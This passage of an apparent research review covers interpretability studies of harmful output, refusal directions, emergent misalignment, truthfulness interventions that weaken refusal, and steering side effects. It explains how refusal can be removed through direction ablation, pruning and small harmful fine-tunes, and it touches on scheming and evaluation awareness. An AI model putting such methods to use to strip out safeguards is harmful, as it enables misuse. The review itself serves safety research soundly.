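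They conclude that producing harmful content is separate from recognising and explaining it. The evidence that recognition is separate is weaker for Llama. After pruning, it still identified nearly all the harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, which would make it a poor choice for content moderation.

These side effects occurred even though the sets of weights for answering, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful requests barely overlapped (the Jaccard overlap between any two was below 0.033). Near-zero overlap with the weights for trivia is therefore not enough to show that pruning is safe for other abilities, because different sets of weights can belong to the same chain of computation.

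The rise in refusals and the weaker instruction following would fit Gao and colleagues' idea of over-compliance, but a proper test would require measuring whether the pruned models also flatter users less and invent fewer facts, which the experiment does not do. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* applies a similar pruning method to sycophancy and also protects some weights from pruning. A useful next step would be to find the weights behind harmful answers and those behind sycophancy in one model, prune each set separately, and measure both failures.

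### Why factual knowledge did not separate

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the method could isolate almost any ability, because if it could, isolating harmful answers would reveal little about safety. They tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using 1,000 trivia questions to select the weights. Harmful answering fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy, and they could not remove the knowledge without also reducing harmful answering in any of the three models.

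This control shows that the method does not find a separate set of weights for every target. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifier gives higher scores to harmful answers with specific, relevant information. A model that has forgotten many facts would therefore score lower even if it complied with harmful requests just as often. Factual knowledge is also a much broader target than harmful answers. The weights behind other narrow behaviours might be just as easy to separate, and the researchers do not claim that harmfulness is unique.

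### How separability develops during training

The same ability can be hard to isolate in one version of a model and easy in a later one. The researchers tested this on six versions of OLMo-3-7B, one from each stage of its training. The table shows the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness that they could achieve for each version while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. For both columns, they gave the model the opening of a harmful answer.

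| Latest training stage | Refusal intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 47.1 | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7 | – |
| Long-context training | 77.6 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more. Refusals and warnings rose from 46% to 96% of replies, and much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. After preference optimisation, pruning worked almost as well when refusal was disabled.

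Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first teaches a model to refuse and then concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in fewer, more separate weights. They call this mechanistic compression. The timing is consistent with this, but preference optimisation may not be the cause, since other things change between stages. The permitted loss of 10 points is also large for a model that starts with about 44% accuracy on TriviaQA, since it amounts to nearly a quarter of the model's correct answers.

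Results from other models partly support this. When pruning could lower accuracy by at most 5 points, it reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 47.5% in its base version. The reduction was already 93.5% in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. But that model refused or added a warning in 48% of its replies before any pruning, so its pre-training data may have included examples of refusal.

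Mistral-7B-Instruct had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 90.4% with refusal intact, but by only 39.7% with refusal disabled, for a loss of at most 10 points. Si and colleagues used an earlier version of this model, so their large reduction in unsafe answers may also have come mainly from extra refusals, which would help explain why over-refusal doubled.

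Among four Qwen models, pruning was also better at separating harmful answers from general ability in the larger ones. It failed to separate them at 1.5 billion parameters, significantly reduced general ability at 7 billion, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion. However, the models in that comparison could still refuse requests. In the hardest test on new requests, the pruned 32-billion-parameter model gave much more harmful answers than the 14-billion-parameter one, so larger models are not necessarily easier to repair.

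### Why later fine-tuning can restore harmful answers

Fine-tuning the pruned models on only 30 harmful examples partly restored their ability to answer harmful requests. Pruning had disrupted one way of producing such answers, but most of the knowledge behind them was still in the remaining weights. Further training can give the zeroed weights new values or strengthen another way of producing the same answers.

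The recovery was incomplete. In a test that combined fine-tuning with a supplied opening, a judge model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unpruned models had a median score of 9. Pruned models had many more low scores, often because their answers were formatted like real instructions but lacked usable details.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and pruning also gave some protection against this. After such training, the pruned models scored 32 to 88% lower for harmfulness than the unpruned ones. But pruning cannot permanently prevent misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can deliberately retrain it to give harmful answers.

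A later method that edits weights without training may have the same limitation. According to *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), results from longer conversations suggest that its edit bypasses the unwanted ability instead of removing it.

### Emergent misalignment depends on other weights

Orgad and colleagues used the same pruning method to find weights that contribute to emergent misalignment. They worked with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each subject, they set aside 1,000 questions and scored the weights using a fine-tuned model's bad answers to those questions. They then set the selected weights to zero in the original model and fine-tuned it on the other 5,000 examples.

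The researchers asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions in two formats. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data. For example, bad financial advice did not count if the model had been trained on bad financial advice.

Pruning the selected weights reduced emergent misalignment, but pruning random weights did not. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one subject also reduced misalignment after fine-tuning on another. The weights selected for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with the weights for trivia. This is consistent with Haseeb and Tahir's results on models trained on the same three kinds of advice, where activations from the three shared attention heads of one misaligned model could partly replace those of another.

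The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the subject of their training. When the researchers tested them on the same questions used to select the weights, their advice was about as bad as that of unpruned models. So pruning limited how far the bad behaviour spread but did not prevent the models from learning it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by contrast, removing a subspace during fine-tuning prevented both the learning and the spread.

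Pruning sometimes harmed other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding after the researchers pruned the weights selected using the sports advice. The results may also not extend to models trained on insecure code. The researchers left out that dataset because, in the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, it causes emergent misalignment only in models specialised for coding. They therefore could not test whether code and advice share weights. That test would have been useful because Li and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for the two.

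The researchers also pruned the weights for harmful answers and then fine-tuned the models on bad advice. This only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by much less than pruning the weights they had selected with bad advice. Harmful answers and emergent misalignment can both involve dangerous advice, but they depend largely on different weights. This result agrees with the contrast Betley and colleagues found between models trained on insecure code and jailbroken models.

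To show that the separation holds in both directions, researchers would also have to prune the weights for emergent misalignment and find that the model still answers harmful requests under a jailbreak. Some overlap would still be possible, because pruning the weights for harmful answers occasionally reduced emergent misalignment.

### From a unified mechanism to a shared one

Earlier versions of the paper, titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, made a stronger claim. Both abstracts say that the compression of harmful abilities "explains emergent misalignment", and that pruning harm-generation weights in a narrow domain substantially reduces this misalignment.

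The revised version's title ends with "Shared Across Harm Types", and its abstract describes the weights for emergent misalignment as a separate finding. This description fits the evidence better. Harmful answers about malware and hate speech share weights, but if a single mechanism produced all harmful output, pruning the harmful-answer weights should have reduced emergent misalignment much more than it did.

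Orgad and colleagues also limit their claim about cause to "necessity but not sufficiency". Removing the selected weights weakens harmful answering, but those weights cannot produce a harmful answer alone. The model stops working if researchers set all its other weights to zero. This would happen with any set this small, since every answer also needs the parts of the model that process language. "Necessity" may also be too strong, because the pruned 32-billion-parameter model still scored 0.46 in the hardest test, and a little fine-tuning restored some of the lost ability in all three models.

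## Checking whether a repair for hallucination weakens refusal

A model can avoid both inventing a fact and helping with a harmful request by declining to answer. If both kinds of refusal depend on the same mechanism, a repair for hallucination could easily change how the model handles harmful requests. The over-compliance hypothesis predicts that such a repair will strengthen refusal of these requests, but some truthfulness methods have weakened it.

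### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism that determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a factual question. They broke the model's activations down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and estimated how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed others.

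When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no such sports figure. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Any prompt formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant activates these features, so they are on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers basketball.

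The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Activating the known-answer features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

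The circuit can also misfire. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several known-answer features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too. The circuit had responded to a familiar name even though the model did not know the answer. The error resembles the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues described, because the paper was in Karpathy's field.

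Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open-weight models. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active mostly on names the model could recall facts about, or mostly on names it couldn't. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question in a set of 100 about unfamiliar people, films, songs and cities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced such refusals, while adding the known-name feature reduced them slightly. They compared the effects of adding these features with those of adding ten random features. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these results are better evidence that the features can control refusal than that they normally do.

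The autoencoder was trained on the base model, yet its features controlled refusal in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produced refusals by reusing a signal already present in the base model.

### How far the two kinds of refusal overlap

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests by a partly different route. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for particular dangers, which the model seems to learn in pre-training, activate more general "harmful request" features, which activate features for refusing. The model therefore refuses a harmful request when it detects a danger, whereas it declines to answer a question when the signal for a known answer is missing. Both routes depend on features for conversations with an assistant and end in similar apologies,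 but the researchers did not measure how much they overlap in between.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared knowledge-based and safety-based refusals in three open-weight models and a further-trained version of each. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had a question about something fictional or unsupported, a sensitive or harmful request, and an answerable version of each. They subtracted the average activation for the answerable prompts from the average for each of the other two types, which gave one direction for knowledge refusal and another for safety refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79.

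The overlap was asymmetric. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The directions for the two kinds of refusal also diverged in the last few layers. In those layers, their shared component promoted words such as "sorry", and the difference between them distinguished words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

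*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B, with a cosine of 0.19 between the most effective directions for the two kinds of refusal. Prompt selection may explain some of the difference. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused and versions that all six answered, so both of their directions also capture whether the model is about to refuse. They also used the same wording for both kinds of request, whereas *Abstention Direction* took its factual questions and harmful instructions from different sources.

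Weakening safety refusal in Qwen3-4B also weakened its ability to admit ignorance, even though the cosine between the directions for the two behaviours was only 0.19. When the researchers asked the model who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film, it was unsure. After they subtracted the safety-refusal direction, it confidently named an invented actress. This is a single example, but in the wider tests, steering with either direction also changed how often the model declined the other kind of question.

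### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. They subtracted the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding this difference made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. The finding led to abliteration, a widely used way of removing refusal from open-weight models.

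Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction is enough for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals to help with crime or hate speech, to give professional advice, and to answer requests that were incomplete or treated the model as human. They calculated a separate direction for each kind in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

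Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. For each model, half the test prompts were ones it had originally refused and half were ones it had answered, so every refusal rate started at 50%. Depending on the direction added, Gemma then refused 92 to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, but also 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made Gemma refuse. For example, one made it stress that it was not human, and another made it give moral reasons. The different kinds of refusal share a small core of sparse autoencoder features and each adds some of its own, which may explain this pattern.

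This result is less surprising than it sounds, because once a model refuses nearly everything, all directions look alike. Removing directions is a more informative test. Removing any one of the 11 reversed no more than 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81.1%. The mixed direction reversed 69.5% in Llama-3-8B and 87.1% in an older Qwen model. Refusal therefore has a common component that a direction from one kind of prompt may miss. (The paper also describes safety refusals as collapsing when only the safety direction is removed, which is hard to square with these figures.)

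Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones seem especially hard to separate. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes classified wrongly refused harmless prompts much like malicious ones. However, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models (r = −0.032). Training can apparently reduce one without increasing the other, even if adding a single direction cannot.

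### Truthfulness methods that weakened refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, measured how making a model more truthful affects its safety. They first tested two existing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and TruthX uses an autoencoder to find a "truthful" direction and edits activations along it. Both methods improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that people must wait before reporting someone missing. Both methods also made the model comply more often with harmful requests from the AdvBench and StrongReject collections.

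With ITI, larger models also complied with some of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The rates were 26.0% for the Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, 8.9% for the one with 13 billion and 20.6% for the one with 70 billion. The paper does not list the unmodified models' rates beside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the compliance was due to ITI.

The researchers then looked for a single hallucination direction. They fine-tuned an adapter on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. The adapter is rank-one, so it can add only multiples of one vector to the residual stream. A positive strength α pushes the model towards wrong answers, and a negative α pushes it away from them. The table gives accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, as judged by an automatic classifier.

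| Strength α | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At strength −2, both changes are small. Accuracy rises by 1.2 points, not much more than the 0.6 points it fell at −1, and unsafe replies on AdvBench rise from about 4 in 500 to about 11. Accuracy clearly improves only from −3 onwards, where the model already gives unsafe replies to more than a quarter of AdvBench requests. At −5, accuracy on TruthfulQA is 11.7 points higher, but the model gives unsafe replies to three quarters of AdvBench requests. No setting in this table combines a large gain in accuracy with a small loss of safety.

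### Could strong steering simply have damaged the model?

A large enough steering vector can break refusal whatever its direction, and Mahmoud and colleagues' steering table doesn't include a random vector of the same size for comparison. Some of the steered replies they print also begin with garbled words, such as "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy", which suggests that the steering disrupted the model's ordinary writing.

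Two findings suggest that damage is not the whole explanation. The garbled openings lead into fluent, relevant replies to harmful requests, whereas a badly damaged model would more likely write nonsense. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also rose, and damage usually lowers accuracy. But a model that reliably chooses popular misconceptions can score below chance on a multiple-choice test, so damage that made its choices more random would raise its score. Whether this could have happened here depends on the test format, which the paper does not specify for this table. An unrelated knowledge test at each strength and a comparison with a random adapter would both help show how much of the result is due to damage.

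The classifier may also have counted some harmless replies as unsafe. The paper's list of successful attacks with ITI includes a request for how to start a fire and make it spread "quickly and safely", which the model answers with a guide to building a campfire in a fire pit. In another example, the model writes a phishing message and then repeats the same sentence about its consequences. The trade-off is probably real at strong settings, since three different methods produced it, but its size is uncertain.

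### Attention heads that support both wrong answers and refusals

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues silenced attention heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed. If I is the fall in an answer's log-probability after silencing, a head's score is:

C = I_wrong − I_right

If silencing a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, its score is the difference, 0.4. The head was raising the wrong answer's log-probability more than the right answer's, so the researchers call it a hallucination head. They found refusal heads in the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful reply.

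The researchers describe the overlap between the two groups of heads as notable. Steering away from hallucination reduced the influence of both groups. When they silenced 20 of the shared heads in the original model and increased the relative contribution of non-refusal heads, harmful compliance rose significantly. This supports the idea that the shared heads help the model refuse, although the increased contribution of non-refusal heads could have caused some of the rise. The test did not measure whether the model also became more truthful, so it does not show that the same heads produce both the greater truthfulness and the weaker refusal.

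The overlap needs a better control. The prompts in both searches gave two options labelled A and B and required a single-letter answer, so a head that handles this format could appear in both lists. The refusal search also used only 157 harmful prompts on which the steering had already broken refusal, which makes it more likely to find heads that the steering affects. One option is to follow Pandey's comparison of sycophancy with unrelated tasks and measure how much the heads for an unrelated A-or-B question overlap with the refusal heads. If they overlapped just as much, the original result would reveal little about hallucination.

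### Keeping fine-tuning away from refusal

Mahmoud and colleagues think the same overlap explains why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so they try to protect refusal while the rest of the model learns. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, and used about 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals to find the features that mattered most for refusing. They used 500 commonsense questions paired with wrong answers to find hallucination features, and dropped any feature that appeared in both sets. The remaining refusal features span a subspace S.

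At each training step, the gradient g determines how the weights will change. The method removes the part of g that lies in S:

g⊥ = g − Π_S(g)

Here Π_S(g) is the projection of g onto the subspace. If S contains only the direction (1, 0) and the gradient is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 4) for training. Training can still change anything at right angles to the protected features, including any part of refusal that the autoencoder missed.

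The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, once with clean data and once with added harmful instructions and harmful answers equal to 10% of the original dataset. The table gives average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tests and the share of unsafe replies on AdvBench.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean data | Unsafe, clean data | Accuracy, with harmful data | Unsafe, with harmful data |
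|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.2 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.7 | 9.2 | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| Ordinary adapter | 76.4 | 2.9 | 75.4 | 55.2 |
| Adapter with orthogonal updates | 75.1 | 0.6 | 73.6 | 4.0 |

Orthogonal updates kept nearly all of the adapter's accuracy gain and prevented most of the loss of refusal. The benefit was much larger with harmful data, because an ordinary adapter lost little refusal on clean data. The paper reports a gain of about 19 points over full fine-tuning on clean data, using an average of 56.2 for full fine-tuning, but the seven scores average 68.7, so the gain is about 6 points.

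Here the researchers did include a random control. When they protected 100 randomly chosen features per layer instead, unsafe replies after training with harmful data rose to 40.0%, so the choice of features matters. The ordinary adapter had no access to the harmful prompts that the new method used, so a fairer comparison is with SAP, an earlier method that received the same prompts. SAP produced slightly fewer unsafe replies than the new method after training with harmful data, at 2.9%, but its average accuracy was only 64.3%.

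On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy was 36.5% after training with orthogonal updates on clean data, compared with 34.8% before fine-tuning and 33.2% with the ordinary adapter. So protecting refusal did not make the model less truthful. The remedy is designed to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal, and the researchers did not apply it to ITI, TruthX or the steering experiment, where improving truthfulness had reduced safety the most. It is therefore unclear whether it could make those three methods safe.

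### Why suppressing hallucination neurons had the opposite effect

Gao and colleagues found that silencing the neurons they had linked to hallucination slightly lowered compliance with jailbreaks, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering away from hallucination greatly raised compliance with harmful requests. These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the drop in compliance did not clearly hold up when Nguyen allowed longer replies.

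The studies also started from different rates of harmful compliance. Gao and colleagues used prompts designed to get past safety training, so harmful compliance had room to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues' unmodified model gave unsafe replies to 0.8% of AdvBench requests, so a repair could have lowered that rate by at most 0.8 percentage points.

More importantly, the two studies changed different things in the model. Gao and colleagues turned down a small set of neurons, which may have made the model safer, but they did not show that it then invented fewer facts. The three methods in the other study rewrite activations across attention heads or along a whole direction. With these methods, the model gave more correct answers, which was the researchers' measure of success, but it became less safe.

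"Truthful" can also mean two things. Mahmoud and colleagues define it as giving correct answers while suppressing as little harmless information as possible, so a needless refusal counts as untruthful. In their main example, the original model declines a question about race and crime, and the "truthful" model answers with statistics. All six of the crime rates it gives end in 44.6 or 44.9, so it probably made them up. If being truthful means not inventing facts, declining would have been the more truthful response.

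Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 20. One repair makes it answer everything, with 60 right and 40 wrong, which raises accuracy by 20 points but prevents no false answers. Another makes it decline 30 of the questions it had got wrong, so it now gets 10 wrong and declines 50. This prevents 30 false answers without changing accuracy.

A repair that weakens the model's tendency to decline could plausibly also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. If a repair strengthens that tendency, the partly shared refusal directions suggest that the model would refuse more harmful requests, and probably more harmless ones. This difference would reconcile the two studies if truthfulness methods such as ITI mostly encourage answering and silencing the neurons mostly encourages declining.

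Neither study tested that explanation, because neither counted right, wrong and declined answers separately. To test it, researchers would need to apply both interventions to the same model, count the three outcomes on questions it can and cannot answer, and measure refusal on harmful and harmless requests. If harmful compliance rose only when the model declined fewer factual questions, a shared tendency to decline would explain both results. If it also rose when the model declined more of them, that would be strong evidence against the over-compliance hypothesis, because the repair would have made the model more cautious about facts while making it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

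## Choosing an intervention and measuring its side effects

An intervention can change behaviours that nobody thought to test. For example, steering towards true answers has weakened refusal. Researchers usually check a few likely side effects after building an intervention. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead steered dozens of behaviours, one at a time, in three open-weight models and measured how each change affected all the other behaviours.

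### Measuring every behaviour after each change

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours of an AI assistant, such as giving examples, correcting a user's misconception and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they calculated a steering vector in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B from about 50 pairs of opposing prompts. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors respectively.

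In the cross-effect matrix, each row is a behaviour the researchers steered and each column is a behaviour they measured. To fill in one entry, they applied the row's vector at five strengths, all within the range where the model still wrote coherently, and sampled four replies to each of 96 prompts at every strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the replies for the column's behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores against strength and averaged the slopes over all prompts. Multiplying this average by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score. For example, a slope of 5 points per unit over a range from −0.02 to 0.02 gives a change of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points.

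The prompts covered six situations, including coding problems, upset customers and borderline harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it could appear. The whole matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. Each steered behaviour had 22 to 33 side effects. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly made it offer more unrequested suggestions.

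As a control, the researchers steered with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, and the scores changed by only about 0.007 points. This suggests that general disturbance does not cause the couplings, but the control covered only six cells of measurements and one random seed.

The scores also depend on the judge. A second model ranked replies nearly the same way as the judge. But one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the most important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed well with the judge on only four of them.

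### One pattern behind many of the side effects

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. At one end, models took more initiative and gave more examples and background explanation, while at the other they gave minimal, punchy answers. Much of what looks like separate side effects is therefore a change between elaborate and terse answers.

Such a pattern can make unrelated failures seem to share a mechanism. If it were the only influence, each entry of the matrix would be a product:

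effect of steering i on behaviour j = aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much more elaborate answers become when behaviour i is steered, and bⱼ is how much the score for behaviour j changes per unit of added elaboration. If an anti-sycophancy vector has a = 0.5, and b is −0.4 for a hallucination score and 0.6 for a refusal score, the vector would lower the hallucination score by 0.2 points and raise the refusal score by 0.3. A researcher might conclude that the three failures have a common cause, even though the vector only made the model write more caveats and explanations.

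On four core safety behaviours, the general pattern accounted for 41%, 43% and 60% of the squared size of the significant effects in the three models. By this measure, it could produce roughly half of the apparent sharing between safety-related behaviours, though this is only a rough guide to sycophancy or hallucination. For 43 to 50% of the individual couplings, most of the effect came from something other than the general pattern.

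Response length does not fully explain the pattern, since it accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the matrix. Overlapping definitions of the behaviours do not fully explain it either, because the strongest pattern in replies from unsteered models accounted for only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance in scores.

This problem mainly affects studies that score free-form answers. Pandey found overlapping heads by comparing activations as models read their prompts, so answer length cannot explain that result. A random vector is a poor control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be almost at right angles to any direction that makes answers more elaborate. A better control is a vector built to make answers more elaborate, applied at matched strength.

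### Why similar directions can have different effects

Ong and colleagues found that overlap between steering vectors, measured by cosine similarity, predicted side effects poorly. Ordinary cosine similarity explained about 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the couplings for held-out behaviours. The best variant explained 23%, but they chose it for each model after seeing the results.

One reason is that cosine is symmetric. The similarity between A and B is the same as the similarity between B and A, but steering A can affect B differently from how steering B affects A. Take a model with a two-dimensional residual stream:

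| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

As in the earlier toy model, the effect on the other behaviour is the dot product of the steering vector with that behaviour's readout:

steering A changes B by (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

steering B changes A by (0.6 × 1) + (0.8 × −1) = −0.2

Steering A raises A by 1 and steering B raises B by 0.6, so both vectors work as intended. The cosine between them is 0.6 in either order, which would wrongly suggest that steering each behaviour raises the other.

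In the real models, when steering towards each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These pairs are a minority, so they cannot explain all the failures of cosine. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour the researchers measured, because some scores change easily whichever vector is used, and cosine does not measure how easily a score changes.

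In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a similarly weak relationship in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 1,176 measurements of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and side effect was 0.29, or 0.04 when signs were ignored. Similarity therefore weakly predicted the direction of a side effect and barely predicted its size. Size depended more on the layer, with average side effects at least twice as large about 42% of the way through the network as at any other depth tested.

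A low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is not evidence that a steering vector is safe. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, vectors more similar to the refusal direction did not raise refusal more. The correlation was slightly negative in all three models, though not clearly different from zero.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They trained a probe for each behaviour on replies from the unsteered model. They then fitted a matrix, W, that predicts the activation a few layers after the steering layer from the activation at the steering layer itself. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is:

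forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ is the probe. The calculation is the same as in the two-dimensional example, except that it also accounts for how the intervening layers change the vector. If those layers double the second coordinate, steering vector B becomes (0.6, 1.6), and its forecast effect on A changes from −0.2 to 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Ordinary cosine similarity was right in 66 to 75% of cases, so the new method's small advantage on this test could be due to chance. The new method did rank a vector's side effects better than cosine similarity overall, and it also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector.

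Its main weakness is that it misses most of the large effects, since the predictions in that top tenth included only 18 to 23% of the largest side effects. How much each behaviour had changed under other vectors was a better guide to which behaviours were likely to change a lot, but this requires earlier steering experiments. The forecast can help researchers decide what to test first, but a prediction that a vector won't change refusal doesn't justify skipping the refusal test.

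### Controls for apparent sharing

Two vectors can have the same effect because they act on the same mechanism, or because many vectors would have that effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* illustrates the problem. The researchers steered OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with sparse autoencoder features, some linked to sycophancy towards evaluators and others to scheming (strategic deception in pursuit of the model's own goals). They measured evaluation awareness, or how well a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. The model had instructions to add type hints (notes about data types) to its code only if it suspected a test, and the prompts imitated the writing of either AI researchers or ordinary users.

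Both groups of features raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that current methods cannot distinguish sycophancy from scheming in this setting. But the experiment used only one steering strength, and the paper describes no control with random features. Such a control would need the same number of randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder, with vectors of the same length and similar activity on ordinary text. If those features raised evaluation awareness just as much, the similarity between the two original groups would not be evidence about sycophancy or scheming.

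Even random controls may not be enough to show that a steering vector is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector intended for one task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector's effect was 0.54, which was larger than a random vector's (0.18) but smaller than those of three structured vectors that were not built for the task (0.61 to 0.67). A comparison with only the random vector would have made the intended vector look task-specific.

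For sycophancy, the control also has to include users who are right. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy study would normally report. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right. Those vectors may just have made the models oppose the user.

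When three people rated the written answers, the vector worked better in DeepSeek than in Qwen3-14B, although it had seemed to work better in Qwen on one score. The steered DeepSeek model stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no clear loss when the user was right. Qwen3-14B improved by less than 2 points.

### Steering only when a failure seems likely

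Constant steering changes every answer, including those that were already good. Gated steering uses a detector to decide when to intervene and how strongly. According to *GAPS* (2026), some methods switch steering on only when the activation matches a chosen condition, while others scale its strength by a probe's output.

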